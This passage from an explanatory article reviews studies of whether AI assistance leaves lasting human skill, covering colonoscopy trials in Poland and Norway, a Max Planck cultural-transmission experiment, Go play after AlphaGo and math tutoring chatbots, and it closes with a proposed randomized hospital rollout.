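| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappears after adjusting for differences between the patients and between the doctors, some of whom did very few procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, so the trial is evidence against lasting learning from the AI as well as against loss of skill.

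In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27%, an odds ratio of 0.73. In the Norwegian trial, the margins of error for the odds ratio ran from 0.79 to 1.34 for the less experienced doctors and from 0.76 to 1.12 for the experienced ones. A smaller decline is therefore possible among these 13 doctors, but one as large as the Polish study's is unlikely.

The Norwegian trial doesn't prove the Polish result wrong. The two studies counted different kinds of growth, and the Norwegian trial was also a before-and-after comparison without a control group. The Norwegian doctors also stopped using the AI altogether, while in Poland it had become routine. Doctors who expect AI help with the next patient may search less carefully than doctors who know they no longer have it.

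### Strategies that people learned from machines

Other research has found gains that persist after people stop using AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) describes an experiment led by Levin Brinkmann and Thomas Eisenmann with 1,155 participants. They tried to maximize their points in a task where the best strategy involved accepting small early losses for much larger gains later. People tend to avoid early losses, so they rarely discover such a strategy on their own.

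The researchers arranged participants into groups with several successive generations. Each generation could watch successful players from the one before and copy them. Some groups contained only people. In others, the first generation also included AI agents that had already learned the best strategy by trial and error. Later generations could learn it only if people passed it on.

One of the 600 people in the groups without AI found the best strategy. People were still using it at the end in 9 of the 15 groups that started with AI agents. This is a gain in human ability, because people carried out the strategy themselves and taught it to others who had never seen the AI agents play.

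Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's strategy must meet three conditions to spread in this way. It must be hard for people to discover, or they wouldn't need the machine. People must also be able to learn it and to see that it works better. The experiment met all three conditions by design, since everyone could see the scores and most people copied the highest scorer, but the strategy still did not last in 6 of the 15 groups. Outside the laboratory, it may take years to see that a method is better, and people who copy their most successful colleague may be copying someone who was just lucky.

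In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than five million moves by professional players of the board game Go from 1950 to 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. Play improved markedly after 2016, when the program AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best players. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these tended to be better than new moves from earlier years.

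Professionals study with programs but play their matches without them, so the improvement is in their own play. The evidence is still a before-and-after comparison, like the Polish one, so other changes in training could have contributed. Some of the gain may also come from memorised openings, which a program will rate highly if players learned them from a similar program. A player who has memorised an opening plays it better, but may not understand the positions that follow.

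### What separates learning from dependence

These studies differ in too many ways for any single comparison to show why some people learned and others didn't, but they suggest a few reasons.

One difference between these cases is whether people can use the machine's output again. The answer to one equation doesn't help with the next, so a student who copies it learns nothing they can use on the test. The strategy of accepting early losses works every time someone plays the game. A mark around a polyp is somewhere in between, because it shows the doctor one polyp they might have missed, but the doctor still has to work out what to look for in the next patient.

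People also have to do some of the work themselves. The strategy in the Max Planck experiment earned points only for people who carried it out, and Go players have to find their own moves in every match. By contrast, students with the plain chatbot could finish their practice without solving anything. But withholding the answer isn't enough. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead solved far more problems than unaided students but learned no more, perhaps because choosing the next step is a large part of the skill, and the hints did some of that for them.

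A third reason is the feedback people get when they work without the AI. Go players who play badly lose games, but a doctor who misses a polyp may never find out. A decline in the doctor's skill could therefore continue unnoticed, and a doctor who has improved gets little confirmation of it.

People who will always have the AI may not mind depending on it, unless they have to catch its mistakes. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the mathematics paper, notes that experts must catch these mistakes wherever AI is fallible.

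Employers can measure how AI use affects unaided skill more reliably than the colonoscopy studies did. A hospital that introduces an AI system in stages could choose at random which doctors receive it first, and have every doctor handle some cases without it throughout the rollout. Results from the doctors still waiting would show how unaided performance changes for reasons other than the AI. If the early users fell behind those doctors on unaided cases, the AI would be the likely cause, and the hospital could test whether regular practice without it restores the skill.
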